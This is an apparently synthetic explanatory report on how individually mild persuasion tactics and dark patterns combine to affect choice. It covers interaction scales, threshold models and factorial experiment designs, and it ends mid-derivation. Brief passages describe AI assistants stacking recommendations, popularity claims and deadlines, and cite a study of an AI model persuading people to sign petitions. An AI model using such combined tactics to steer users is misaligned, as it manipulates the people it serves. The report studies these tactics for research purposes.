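# Measuring the combined effect of individually mild persuasion tactics on choice

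## Persuasion tactics, dark patterns and the question of their combined effect

An influence tactic is a single identifiable feature of a message or screen that is meant to sway someone's choice. Salespeople, charities, websites and AI assistants all use such tactics, often applying several to the same decision, at once or in sequence. Psychologists have studied single tactics for well over half a century. The effect of a combination is harder to determine, because knowing how strong each tactic is alone is not enough to predict their combined effect.

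In an invented example, a customer has just opened an account with an online backup service, and the last screen offers a storage plan that is free for a month and then costs $5 a month. Below the offer are two circles, one for adding the plan and one for declining it, which takes one tap. The circle for adding the plan is already filled in when the screen opens and has the word "recommended" next to it. A line above both circles says that most new customers add the plan.

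Suppose 1,000 people reach this screen and 240 take the plan. Some of them wanted backup storage and would have chosen the plan on a blank form. Others took it because of the filled circle, the label or the line about other customers, and a few perhaps only because all three were there. The count of 240 does not show what share each tactic accounts for or what share comes only from the combination, and counting more customers on the same screen would not show it either.

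### The common tactics

Seven tactics recur in this research, five of which are defined here. A popularity claim is a statement that many other people have chosen the option. An appeal to authority associates the option with an expert or with mere signs of expertise, such as a title or a lab coat. Scarcity wording is a statement that the supply or the time left to decide is limited. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A recommendation label marks one option as recommended, often without stating who recommends it or why.

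The other two tactics discourage refusal. Shaming wording, which designers call confirmshaming, makes people decline in words that reflect badly on them. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) observed in *Dark Patterns at Scale* that many of these messages begin with "No thanks". Extra steps to decline make saying no slower than saying yes. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such friction "sludge", and UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells subscriptions with one click but makes readers phone during limited hours to cancel.

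A single tactic can also vary in strength. Cialdini (2001) describes a street experiment from the late 1960s in which a man stood on a busy New York pavement and stared at nothing in the sky, and 4 percent of passers-by looked up too. With five men staring, 18 percent looked up, and with fifteen, 40 percent. The phrases "most customers" and "97 percent of customers" on a screen may therefore be the same tactic at different strengths.

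### Where the research comes from

The older of two research traditions is the study of compliance, or what makes people say yes to a request. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini began with people who make requests for a living. Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* that salespeople and fundraisers whose methods fail either change them or go out of business, while those whose methods work teach them to trainees, so the methods in wide use are probably effective. Cialdini studied these trades through participant observation and sorted their methods under six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity.

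The argument is good for finding candidate tactics but weaker for identifying which part of a sales routine works. Routines survive in business as a whole, so a useless line can last for years alongside an effective one.

Cialdini's examples include an early test of combined tactics. Amram Knishinsky, a former student who owned a beef-importing company, had the firm's telephone salespeople call three random samples of customers. One sample heard the standard sales request. Another also heard, truthfully, that Australian beef would soon be scarce, and bought more than twice as much. The last sample heard about the shortage and also that the news came from the company's exclusive sources, and these customers increased their orders by more than 600 percent. The experiment had no group that heard about exclusive sources without hearing about the shortage. Such a group would have been hard to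 include, because a claim of exclusivity needs some piece of news to attach to. So nobody can tell from these figures whether exclusivity has a strong effect in general or only when combined with scarcity.

The newer tradition comes from web design. On 8 July 2010, the designer Harry Brignull proposed the term "dark patterns" for interfaces built with care, and with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing what they otherwise would not. Designers already used the term "antipattern", but for the results of laziness or error. Examples in his post, *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), included airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked and mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before they let anyone unsubscribe. Brignull left out outright scams and asked readers for cases from above-board companies. According to *Dr Harry Brignull*, a profile on Deceptive Patterns,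 the website he founded the same year, this vocabulary has since entered law and regulation.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves every option open and hardly alters its cost, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Banning junk food is not a nudge, because it removes an option. Dark patterns and nudges share many of the same mechanisms. A default can enrol workers in a pension they would be glad of or add unrequested travel insurance to a basket, and it works in both cases because people tend to leave things as they are. Experimenters can therefore measure both in the same way. Which of them wrongs the user is a separate question, on which accounts of manipulation differ.

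Mathur and colleagues sent an automated browser through about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 of them, roughly 11 percent. This is a minimum, because the program could read only text and visited only a sample of product pages. Human inspectors found far more among subscription sellers. In early 2024, officials from 27 consumer protection authorities checked the sites and apps of 642 traders in an exercise run by the international network ICPEN. They found at least one dark pattern at 75.7 percent of the traders and two or more at 66.8 percent (ICPEN, 2024), so nearly nine in ten of the traders with any dark pattern had more than one. Two patterns on one site may not affect the same decision, so this figure overstates how often customers face a true combination. Still, users of these services seldom meet one tactic alone, as they would in a study that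 tests one at a time.

### Two meanings of "mild"

People who call a tactic mild may mean that it applies little pressure, with no threat and an easy way to refuse. Or they may mean that it has a small effect, so that few people choose differently because of it. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence does not justify inferring one from the other.

A tactic that hardly anyone would call pressure can have a large effect. In 1998 the Chicago restaurant owner Gordon Sinclair had too many customers who booked a table and then didn't come or call. His receptionist had been telling people to call if their plans changed. Sinclair had her ask whether they would call, and then wait for an answer. According to Cialdini, the no-show rate fell from 30 to 10 percent.

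Strong pressure can also fail to change behavior. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, a scientist ordered volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and 65 percent continued to the maximum shock. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a variation in which the scientist said to stop while the supposed victim insisted that the shocks continue. No volunteer gave another shock. The victim's insistence was strong pressure by any observer's standard and had no visible effect, though the scientist was pushing the other way.

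Even when an inducement is money, how strong it looks is a poor guide to its effect. Rhoads and Cialdini also cite a postal survey in which 21 percent of people replied when offered nothing, 23 percent when promised $50 for replying, and 52 percent when a $5 cheque came with the questionnaire.

It is safer to use "mild" only for the pressure a tactic applies and to measure its effect separately. Otherwise, "mild dark pattern" sounds like a finding that the tactic did little harm. The standard example is Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), in which the version of an identity-theft-plan offer that they labelled mild more than doubled enrolment. That label also covered several features together. The screens reproduced by Deceptive Patterns show an option in bold marked "recommended", followed by two more pages for anyone who tried to decline. Whether each feature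 had a mild effect on its own is a separate question.

### How an experiment measures the effect

Sinclair's figures compare callers before the change with callers after it, so other changes in between, such as in the season or the kind of diner, may have affected the results. Random assignment deals with this problem. A computer gives each person who reaches the backup screen an equal chance of seeing the version with the three tactics or a plain version with the same offer and no circle filled in. Those who see the plain screen are the control group.

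Since only the coin toss decides who sees which screen, the groups will on average be alike in income, patience, desire for backup storage and all unrecorded traits. Any gap between their choices comes from either the screen or chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. Companies run such comparisons, called A/B tests, on their own customers. Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that dark patterns have spread because of the results of these tests, which firms keep secret.

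The usual outcome is the choice rate, the share of people who take the option that the tactics favour. Suppose 1,000 people see a plan offered with the tactics and another 1,000 see it without them. If 240 people in the first group and 120 in the second take the plan, the choice rates are 24 and 12 percent. About 120 people in the first group would have taken the plan without the tactics, so the combination produced a net increase of about 120. The increase is net because the tactics may have put some people off while winning over a larger number.

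There are three common ways to express the gap. The difference is 12 percentage points (24 minus 12). The ratio of the two rates is 2, so the tactics doubled acceptance, or raised it by 100 percent. The third way compares the odds, which are the number of people who accept divided by the number who do not. The odds are 120 to 880, or 0.14, on the plain screen and 240 to 760, or 0.32, on the other, which makes them 2.3 times as high. Odds are useful because they can always double, whereas a choice rate of 60 percent cannot, since no rate can pass 100 percent. Doubling the odds at 60 percent takes the rate to 75 percent.

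The choice of measure can change which tactic looks stronger. The table compares the invented screen with two real results. In one, reported by Cialdini, a veterans' charity enclosed free address labels with its appeal. In the other, from Rhoads and Cialdini, students were asked to give blood once, either straight away or after refusing a request to give it weekly for a year.

| Tactic | Choice rate without | Choice rate with | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
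|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup screen (invented) | 12% | 24% | 12 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Free address labels | 18% | 35% | 17 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Larger request first | 33% | 55% | 22 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The larger request has a bigger effect than the address labels in percentage points, a smaller one as a ratio of rates, and an equal one in odds. All three comparisons are correct, but readers can't check a report that gives only one of them without the underlying rates. Accounts of the same experiment can also differ. In 1955 researchers in Texas counted how many pedestrians followed a man across the street against the light, and more did so when he wore a suit. Cialdini puts the increase at 350 percent, which would be four and a half times as many people. Rhoads and Cialdini write that three and a half times as many followed, which is an increase of 250 percent.

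### Why the parts can mislead

An experiment that compares one screen combining several tactics with one plain screen measures the effect of the whole bundle, but not of each tactic. Testing each tactic alone measures the separate effects. Checklists of forbidden designs similarly judge each design on its own. Judging tactics separately can overstate or understate their combined effect.

Suppose each of the three tactics on the backup screen, used alone, raises acceptance from 12 to 14 percent. A reviewer who objects only to tactics that raise acceptance by five points or more would approve them all. Together they might still raise acceptance to 24 percent if, for instance, customers distrust a seller's recommendation until they read that most other people followed it. The screen would then have doubled sales of a plan that many of its buyers did not want.

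If each tactic alone instead lifted acceptance to 18 percent, the same reviewer would reject all three. Together, though, they might look so much like a sales pitch that customers grow wary and acceptance drops back to 13 percent. The combined screen would then barely change what people do, but a reviewer who added up the separate effects would have expected 30 percent and judged it worse than any of the tactics alone.

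Choice rates alone do not show harm, either. Cialdini contrasts a headache remedy advertised on real scientific evidence with one advertised by actors in lab coats. Both campaigns use authority and could raise sales by the same amount, but buyers in the first case get a medicine that works. A combination of tactics that moves many people towards something they need may be unobjectionable, so its measured effect has to be read together with what people were told and what they got.

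AI assistants make these problems more pressing. A sign-up screen is fixed, so its owner can test it before publishing it, and an outsider can copy it and test it again. An assistant asked about backup plans writes a new answer each time, and may put a recommendation, a remark about what most people choose and a reminder that an offer ends on Friday into one short paragraph. Each of the seven tactics listed above can be present or absent, which gives 128 combinations, 120 of them with two or more tactics, even before the wording or order varies. The developer may never have chosen the combination a particular customer reads, let alone tested it. A checklist of tactics is little help, because an honest and useful answer to a customer who asked for a recommendation may well include one, along with the plan's true popularity and the true date the offer ends.

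## What it means for tactics to add up

A reviewer who tests three tactics one at a time and sums their effects assumes that the effects add, in percentage points, when a seller uses the tactics together, but they may not. Researchers call the difference between a combination's measured effect and the effect predicted from its parts an interaction. The prediction is the difficult part because there are several sensible ways to make it, and they give different answers.

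In a hypothetical experiment, a seller randomly assigns customers to four versions of an offer to test two tactics, A and B. With neither tactic, 11 percent accept. With A alone 16 percent accept, with B alone 18 percent, and with both 25 percent. The groups are so large that chance explains none of the differences. Real studies rarely have groups this large, and measuring an interaction takes far more people than measuring a single effect.

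### Four predictions from the same figures

The simplest method adds percentage points. A raises acceptance by 5 points and B by 7, so together they should raise it by 12, to 23 percent. The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write the interaction on this scale as

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

where p11 is the rate with both factors present, p10 and p01 are the rates with only one, and p00 is the rate with neither. Their subject is the causes of disease, but the algebra is the same for tactics. Here it gives 25 − 16 − 18 + 11, or 2 points. A positive result means that the combination is more than additive, and a negative one that it is less.

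Another method multiplies the ratios. A makes the rate 1.45 times as high (16 divided by 11) and B makes it 1.64 times as high, so together they should make it 2.38 times as high, or 26.2 percent. This prediction is 3.2 points above the sum because B enlarges the group that A brought in as well as the original 11 percent. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when each factor raises the rate, multiplying always predicts a higher combined rate than adding.

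The same can be done with odds, which are 11 to 89 with neither tactic. A multiplies the odds by 1.54 and B by 1.78, so the two together should multiply them by 2.74. That gives odds of 0.34, or a choice rate of 25.3 percent.

The last method starts from the 89 people in every hundred who would refuse the plain offer. Used alone, tactic A persuades 5 of them and tactic B persuades 7. If the two tactics work independently on these people, 89 × 84/89 × 82/89, or 77.4 of every hundred people, still refuse, and 22.6 percent accept. This is slightly below the sum of 23 percent because a few people would be persuaded by either tactic but can accept only once.

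| How the effects combine | Predicted rate with both | The observed 25% is |
|---|---|---|
| Each tactic independently converts refusers | 22.6% | 2.4 points higher |
| Percentage points add | 23.0% | 2.0 points higher |
| Odds ratios multiply | 25.3% | almost the same |
| Ratios of rates multiply | 26.2% | 1.2 points lower |

Three researchers could therefore agree on all four rates and still differ on whether the tactics reinforce each other, interfere with each other, or have no interaction worth mentioning.

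This also happens in real data. In figures on lung cancer that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk was 0.11 percent for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 1.51 percent for the last group, about a third of the actual risk. Multiplying them predicts about 5.8 percent, which is more than the actual risk. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, additive or multiplicative. Saying only that two tactics interact is therefore not very informative, because it may mean only that both of them work.

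Changing the scale cannot remove a crossover interaction, in which one tactic's effect reverses direction when another is present. If the combination in the invented experiment had produced 14 percent acceptance, A would have raised acceptance from 11 to 16 percent when used alone but lowered it from 18 to 14 percent when added to B. Any scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones would show this reversal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

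Manhardt and Duane (2026), in *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, may have found that a nudge that helped players on its own hurt them when combined with a second nudge. Their 181 players could open up to ten boxes, one at a time. Each box showed a sum of money, which the player had to accept immediately or lose for good. Some players saw a counter of opened boxes, some saw a social-proof message, and some saw both. Of all eight groups, players who saw only the counter did best, averaging $192.21, and those who saw both the counter and the message did worst, averaging $181.83. The regression estimates imply that the counter was worth about $4 to a player who saw no other nudge and cost about $4.60 to one who also saw the message.

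This is weak evidence. Each group had only about 23 players, and the interaction narrowly passed the usual 5 percent test of significance on one measure of success and failed it on another. The outcome was also how well people did in a game, and a nudge that lowers someone's winnings may still have changed their behavior.

### The threshold model

The odds calculation, which came closest to the invented result, is based on a simple model of choice. In this model, everyone who sees an offer has some unobservable inclination to accept it, and accepts if that inclination passes a threshold. A tactic increases everyone's inclination by the same small amount. Most people were already above the threshold or too far below it for the increase to matter, so the tactic changes only the choices of people who were just below it.

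The number of people just short of the threshold depends on where it falls. If inclinations follow a bell curve and most people refuse, the threshold is in the thin upper tail, with few people near it. Each push brings a thicker part of the curve up to the threshold, so the next push of the same size converts more people. Once the middle of the curve has passed the threshold, each further push converts fewer. The table shows the effect of successive pushes of half a standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread, on an offer that 2.3 percent of people would accept unprompted.

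| Number of equal pushes | Choice rate | Gain from the latest push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | |
| 1 | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| 3 | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 50.0% | 19.1 points |
| 5 | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
| 6 | 84.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 | 93.3% | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 97.7% | 4.4 points |

So the same tactic can gain 4 points on one offer and 19 on another without pushing anybody harder. This is another reason not to treat a small measured effect as a fixed property of a tactic.

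For the invented experiment, the model predicts 24.7 percent for the combination if inclinations follow a bell curve. If they follow the logistic curve, which has a similar shape with slightly fatter tails, the model is equivalent to multiplying odds ratios and predicts 25.3 percent. The observed 25 percent falls between the two. So the combined effect was 2 points larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is what one would expect if neither tactic changed how strongly the other shifted people's inclinations.

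When most people already accept an offer, the same two tactics together add less than the sum of their separate effects. If 75 percent accept without either tactic, the bell-curve model predicts 81.8 percent acceptance with A alone, 83.8 percent with B alone and 88.8 percent with both. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline would give 90.6 percent. Someone who tested the tactics on an unpopular offer and then on a popular one might conclude that they reinforce each other in the first case and interfere with each other in the second, even though only the baseline acceptance rate differs.

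The extra 2 points are still real. VanderWeele and Knol note that additive interaction can sometimes reveal people for whom an outcome occurs only when both causes are present. In the invented experiment, if neither tactic puts anyone off, at least 2 in every 100 customers accept only because they met both. In the threshold model, these customers start too far below the threshold for either tactic alone to be enough, but close enough for the two together. If one tactic puts some customers off and they change their minds when they see the other, the four rates are no longer enough to show that such people exist.

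### Why a combination might do less than the sum

The simplest explanation for a combined effect smaller than the sum is that the two tactics work through the same mechanism. A line saying that most customers choose a plan and a "bestseller" badge both convey that the plan is popular, so a customer who has noticed one learns little from the other. If A wins over only people whom B would have won over anyway, the combination does no better than B alone, at 18 percent. If A and B win over entirely different people, the combination reaches the full 23 percent. Overlap therefore predicts a result between the stronger tactic's own rate and the sum.

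*When Incentives and Nudges Meet* (2025) applies this reasoning to finance departments that set budgets for undervalued policies. Adding a nudge achieves nothing if nearly all departments respond to a financial incentive, but the combination can work better than either alone if some respond to the incentive and others to the nudge.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight ways for an AI model to get people to sign a petition. Seven relied mainly on one technique each, such as stirring emotion or raising the prospect of regret, and the eighth let the model draw on all seven. All eight increased signing by fairly similar amounts. If the techniques had worked separately and their effects had added up, the mixed strategy should have increased signing far more than the others, so the result hints that the effects overlap. However, the model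 chose its techniques as each conversation went along, so the comparison does not show what using all seven fully would do.

Suspicion of the seller could weaken the combined effect of tactics more than overlap between them does. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Friestad and Wright describe how people learn about sellers' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Once someone recognises a tactic, its meaning changes for them. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a hygiene grade. A diner who has never thought about why a business might leave it out may assume there was a glitch, while one who has may think the restaurant is hiding it. The three tactics on the backup screen may be easier to recognise as a sales pitch when they appear together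 than when they appear separately.

If combining tactics makes people suspicious, the combination could do worse than its best part, or even worse than the plain offer, and whether it does should depend on who is speaking. The marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson tested whether the speaker matters by varying the number of favourable claims about a product. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), people's impressions peaked at three claims when they knew that the source wanted to persuade them, and growing scepticism explained the fall after that. Impressions did not peak at three when the source had no such motive.

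Three is not a universal limit. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the peak only among consumers who were not forming mental images as they read. In an experiment from marketing scholar Rhia Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!*, 969 people read between one and ten favourable reviews of a restaurant, all by the same reviewer. A second review was enough to make the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased. The two impressions cancelled out, and people liked the restaurant no better after ten reviews than after one. Since 84 percent of them expected a reviewer to post only once, Catapano suggests that people become suspicious when persuasion exceeds what is normal for the setting. Shoppers used to crowded sales pages may tolerate much more persuasion.

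These experiments counted claims and reviews and mostly measured opinions, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a default and a popularity line together change what people buy. Recognising a tactic also does not always hurt the seller. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, showed that thinking about persuasion can make people view the seller more favourably when the tactic is credible. The meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reports that most studies find less favourable evaluations but that results vary considerably. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that researchers still need theory to explain the effects they have found. The model is a good reason to look for a backlash, but researchers cannot yet use it to calculate when one will occur.

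People can scrutinize a message more closely without distrusting it. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments. On the peripheral route, they think little about the message and rely on cues such as an expert's name or a product's popularity. The route they take depends on their motivation and ability to think about the message. Most of the tactics in this field are peripheral cues. Kaptein and Duplinsky (2013), in *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance*, suggest that combining such cues can backfire by making people think harder, which weakens every cue. They offered this to explain why adverts with three appeals drew fewer clicks than adverts with one, but they did not measure how carefully people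 read the adverts.

If scrutiny is the cause, the outcome should depend on the quality of the offer. Catapano recounts an older experiment in which undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a campus policy, with either three or nine arguments. Students with little at stake were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with more at stake read more carefully, and nine arguments persuaded them more than three if the arguments were strong, but less if they were weak. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by attaching the same set of tactics to a good plan and to a poor one. If scrutiny is the cause, the tactics should help the good plan and hurt the poor one, whereas distrust of the seller should hurt both.

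People may also average the strength of what they see rather than add it up. Nordmo and Selart (2015), in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, review evidence that weak or irrelevant claims dilute strong ones, and that buyers will sometimes pay less for a bundle after the seller adds a few poor items. In their second experiment, weak claims made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, but only if they were strongly disposed to resist pressure. Dilution would make a strong tactic less effective when paired with a weak one, but it gives no reason to expect a loss from combining two equally strong tactics.

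### Why it might do more

Constant pushes alone bring the invented combination to about 25 percent, so only a rate clearly above that would need a psychological explanation of why the tactics help each other.

Tactics with different mechanisms could have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects if they act on the same person's decision. If A moves one kind of customer and B moves another, the effects simply add. Suppose instead that 22 percent of customers notice an offer and half of those accept, so 11 percent accept overall. A is a bright label that raises the share who notice to 32 percent, and overall acceptance to 16 percent. B is a popularity claim that raises acceptance among those who notice to about 82 percent, and overall acceptance to 18 percent. With both in place, 82 percent of 32 percent accept, which matches the 26.2 percent predicted by multiplying the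 ratios. Multiplication is the natural rule for causes that act at successive stages. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, uses it because early risks create a vulnerable group on which later risks act.

The combined effect could be even larger if customers have two separate objections and each tactic removes only one. Someone who doubts a plan's quality and dislikes filling in forms will refuse if the seller only adds a reassuring label or only fills in the form, but may accept if the seller does both. A pair of tactics that has almost no effect separately but a large effect together would be a sign of this.

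Fatigue may also affect how tactics combine. Resisting a sales attempt takes effort, and a customer who has brushed off several tactics may have less effort to spare for the next. If so, order should matter, and a tactic should work better late in a sequence than it does alone. The nearest evidence comes from Shu and Carlson's work. Nordmo and Selart report its finding that people under heavy mental strain were more persuaded by a fourth claim, the point at which unstrained people had become sceptical. This supports the idea that strained people resist less. But the experimenters caused the strain, not the tactics, so we still don't know whether a few mild tactics tire anybody enough to matter.

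Finally, one tactic may hide another. People have limited attention, and Wilson, Darke and Sengupta argue that guarding against one kind of tactic can leave consumers more vulnerable to others they would otherwise recognise, such as an inconspicuous footnote that limits an offer. A prominent countdown clock might have little or no effect on sales by itself but still distract a wary customer from a box that the seller has already ticked. If one tactic hides another in this way, the hidden one should be more effective when both are present, and fewer people should recall it afterwards.

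Several of these processes can operate on the same screen and offset one another. Even when the combined effect exactly equals the sum of the separate effects, there might be a good deal of both support and suspicion. Separating the two requires measures beyond the choice rate, such as how much people trusted the seller, what they remembered and how long they spent reading.

### Which scale suits which question

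Percentage points are the natural scale for measuring how many people a combination affects. If a million customers see the invented offer, the two tactics together lead 140,000 more of them to accept, which is 20,000 more than the separate tests predicted. An official deciding which screens to investigate first needs these numbers. Ratios can lead to the wrong priorities, as the asbestos figures show. Clearing smokers' homes first would save more lives, because asbestos added 3.55 percentage points to smokers' risk of lung cancer and 0.56 to non-smokers'. Someone comparing ratios might clear non-smokers' homes first, because asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 for non-smokers and by less than 5 for smokers.

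Ratios fit choices made in successive stages, such as noticing an offer and then accepting it. Odds ratios or the threshold model suit tests of whether one tactic changes the force of another, particularly when studies start from very different choice rates, because they allow for the thin tail and the ceiling. The independent-conversion rule is a useful benchmark when each tactic has a separate chance of persuading someone who would otherwise refuse, as with two emails sent a week apart.

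Researchers often test for interaction on whichever scale their software uses by default. They usually analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which tests on the odds scale unless someone does extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, in which 61 percent of the studies assessed whether one factor changed the effect of another, but only one study reported the interaction on the additive scale. They recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures and, where possible, the underlying rates. For two tactics, those are the rates with neither tactic, with each alone and with both, and a reader can work out every prediction in this comparison from them. A report that gives only "no significant interaction" from a logistic regression could describe the invented experiment accurately and still leave out the 20,000 extra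 customers.

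## Experimental designs and the samples they need

Many experiments on combined tactics did not measure all four choice rates needed to calculate an interaction, either because the experimenters were asking a different question or because extra groups cost money. The versions of the screen an experiment included, and the number of people who saw each, mostly determine what it can establish about a combination.

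### What each design can measure

The design that needs the smallest sample compares a screen that uses every tactic with one that uses none. It measures only the tactics' combined effect, which may be all a court needs to know about one company's page.

If a study has a group for each tactic alone, as well as groups for the plain offer and for all the tactics together, two tactics require four groups, which cover every combination. Three tactics require five groups, which can't show which tactics interact. Suppose 11 percent accept the plain offer and 16, 18 and 14 percent accept with one tactic each. Adding the gains predicts 26 percent for all three together. If 30 percent accept, the extra 4 points could come from any of the three pairs, or only from all three tactics at once. Even a result of exactly 26 percent is ambiguous, because the tactics in one pair may reinforce each other by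 4 points while those in another pair interfere by the same amount.

Some researchers leave out the plain version. In the first experiment by Kaptein and Duplinsky, 44 students ranked twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the Canadian winter, then received advice on revising the ranking. Ten students heard that the advice came from an arctic expert, and 12 heard that it came from other students. The other 22 received advice from both sources, which mostly agreed for 10 of them and mostly disagreed for 12. Because nobody received advice without a source, researchers can use the data to compare two sources with one, but not to calculate what either source added or how the two interacted. With only about 11 people in each group, a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for persuasion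 research.

A full factorial experiment switches each tactic on or off independently, so every combination appears. Two tactics make four versions, and four tactics make 16. This is the only design that measures every interaction separately. It also needs fewer people than testing each tactic in its own experiment, because each person's choice counts towards the estimate for every tactic. If 1,600 people take part in an experiment on four tactics, about 800 see the popularity claim and 800 do not, with the same split for the other three. Four separate experiments of the same precision would need 1,600 people each.

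*Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) explains that factorial designs usually need fewer participants than a series of single-factor experiments. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes an HIV care trial whose planners calculated that they could test five components on 512 people instead of the 2,560 needed for five separate experiments. This saving applies to estimates of each component's average effect across the versions with and without the others, but not to estimates of interactions.

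A study can also be factorial without testing any combination of tactics. *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025) reports an online video study of digital overlays on the physical world, with 74 participants. The experimenters crossed four dark patterns, including urgency and hidden information, with three kinds of thing the overlay was attached to. They did not cross the patterns with each other, so no video paired urgency with hidden information.

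The second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz crossed four versions of the answer buttons with five versions of the message, dividing 3,777 people into 20 groups of about 190. A participant could see a popularity claim together with either a preselected "accept" or a "recommended" label. The preselected answer and the label were alternatives, so nobody saw both, and nobody saw the popularity claim with the scarcity warning. The design therefore would not cover the backup screen, which combines a preselected answer, a label and a line about other customers.

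#### Fractional factorials

When sixteen versions are too many, an experimenter can run a chosen half of them, which is called a fractional factorial design. For example, if the four tactics are a popularity claim, a recommendation label, a default and shaming wording, the experimenter could keep the eight versions with an even number of tactics.

The experimenter estimates the interaction between the popularity claim and the label by comparing versions that have both or neither with versions that have only one. The same method gives the interaction between the default and the shaming wording. The table shows that both comparisons use the same groups of versions.

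| Tactics on the screen | Are the popularity claim and label both on or both off? | Are the default and shaming both on or both off? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Popularity, label | Yes | Yes |
| Default, shaming | Yes | Yes |
| All four | Yes | Yes |
| Popularity, default | No | No |
| Popularity, shaming | No | No |
| Label, default | No | No |
| Label, shaming | No | No |

So the experiment measures only the sum of two interactions, popularity with label and default with shaming. If the first adds 6 points and the second subtracts 6, the experimenter will see zero. Statisticians call such effects aliased. The popularity-default interaction is likewise aliased with the label-shaming interaction, and popularity-shaming with label-default. Each tactic's average effect is aliased with the interaction among the other three. This half also contains no version with a single tactic,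 so it cannot show directly what any tactic does alone.

Fractional designs are good for screening, when a researcher wants to know which of many tactics matter most and can assume that interactions are small. That assumption is in doubt in research on combinations. Having more tactics can reduce the problem. With five tactics and a well-chosen 16 of the 32 versions, all ten pairwise interactions can be estimated separately from each other, and each is aliased only with an interaction among three tactics.

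#### Varying only the number

Shu and Carlson varied the number of favourable claims people read, and Catapano varied the number of restaurant reviews. That makes sense for reviews, which are much alike. A default, a popularity claim and a label are not interchangeable, so the order in which an experimenter adds them can change the shape of the curve relating acceptance to the number of tactics. Suppose they raise acceptance by 6, 3 and 1 percentage points from a base of 12 percent, and the effects add. Adding them from strongest to weakest gives rates of 12, 18, 21 and 22 percent, which looks like diminishing returns, while the reverse order gives 12, 13, 16 and 22 percent, as if the tactics were reinforcing each other.

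Drawing the tactics at random for each person solves this. The average rates then rise in a straight line, from 12 to 15.3, 18.7 and 22 percent. An experimenter who also records which tactics each person saw has in effect run a full factorial experiment and can analyse it as one.

### Screens in sequence

Sellers often spread their tactics over several screens, and a customer who accepts on one screen never sees the next. In the version that Luguri and Strahilevitz labelled aggressive, someone who kept refusing went through six screens, some with a ten-second countdown. Ranking the tactics by the share of people who gave in at each screen can produce the wrong order, because everyone who reaches a later screen has already refused at least once.

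In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people see an offer. Of these, 600 will never accept it and 400 are undecided. The tactics on the first two screens each persuade half of the undecided people who see them, and the tactic on the third screen persuades 80 percent.

| Screen | People who reach it | Waverers among them | Acceptances | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 20.0% |
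| 2 | 800 | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 700 | 100 | 80 | 11.4% |

The third tactic is by far the strongest, but it looks weakest in the last column. On the first screen, it would have persuaded 320 people. The second tactic is as strong as the first but appears little more than half as effective. This selection could also hide fatigue. Even if refusing twice wore people down and made waverers give in more easily on later screens, the share who accept might still fall.

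An experimenter can rank the tactics by randomising their order and comparing how each performs when it comes first. To find out what the later screens add, the experimenter can randomise where the sequence stops and count acceptances among everyone who started it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment allows this kind of comparison because its aggressive version began with the same two screens as the mild one. The difference in total acceptances between the two groups measures the combined effect of the four further screens, but not the effect of each one.

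A seller deciding whether to add a third screen needs to randomise again among people who have refused twice, showing some the new tactic and others the plain question once more. The result applies only to these people, but nobody else would reach the third screen.

### Why interactions need large samples

Factorial designs measure interactions, but imprecisely. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, derives this larger sample size from the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

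Suppose N people are split equally among the four versions in a two-by-two experiment, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of tactic A is the average rate in the two groups that saw it minus the average rate in the two that did not. It compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

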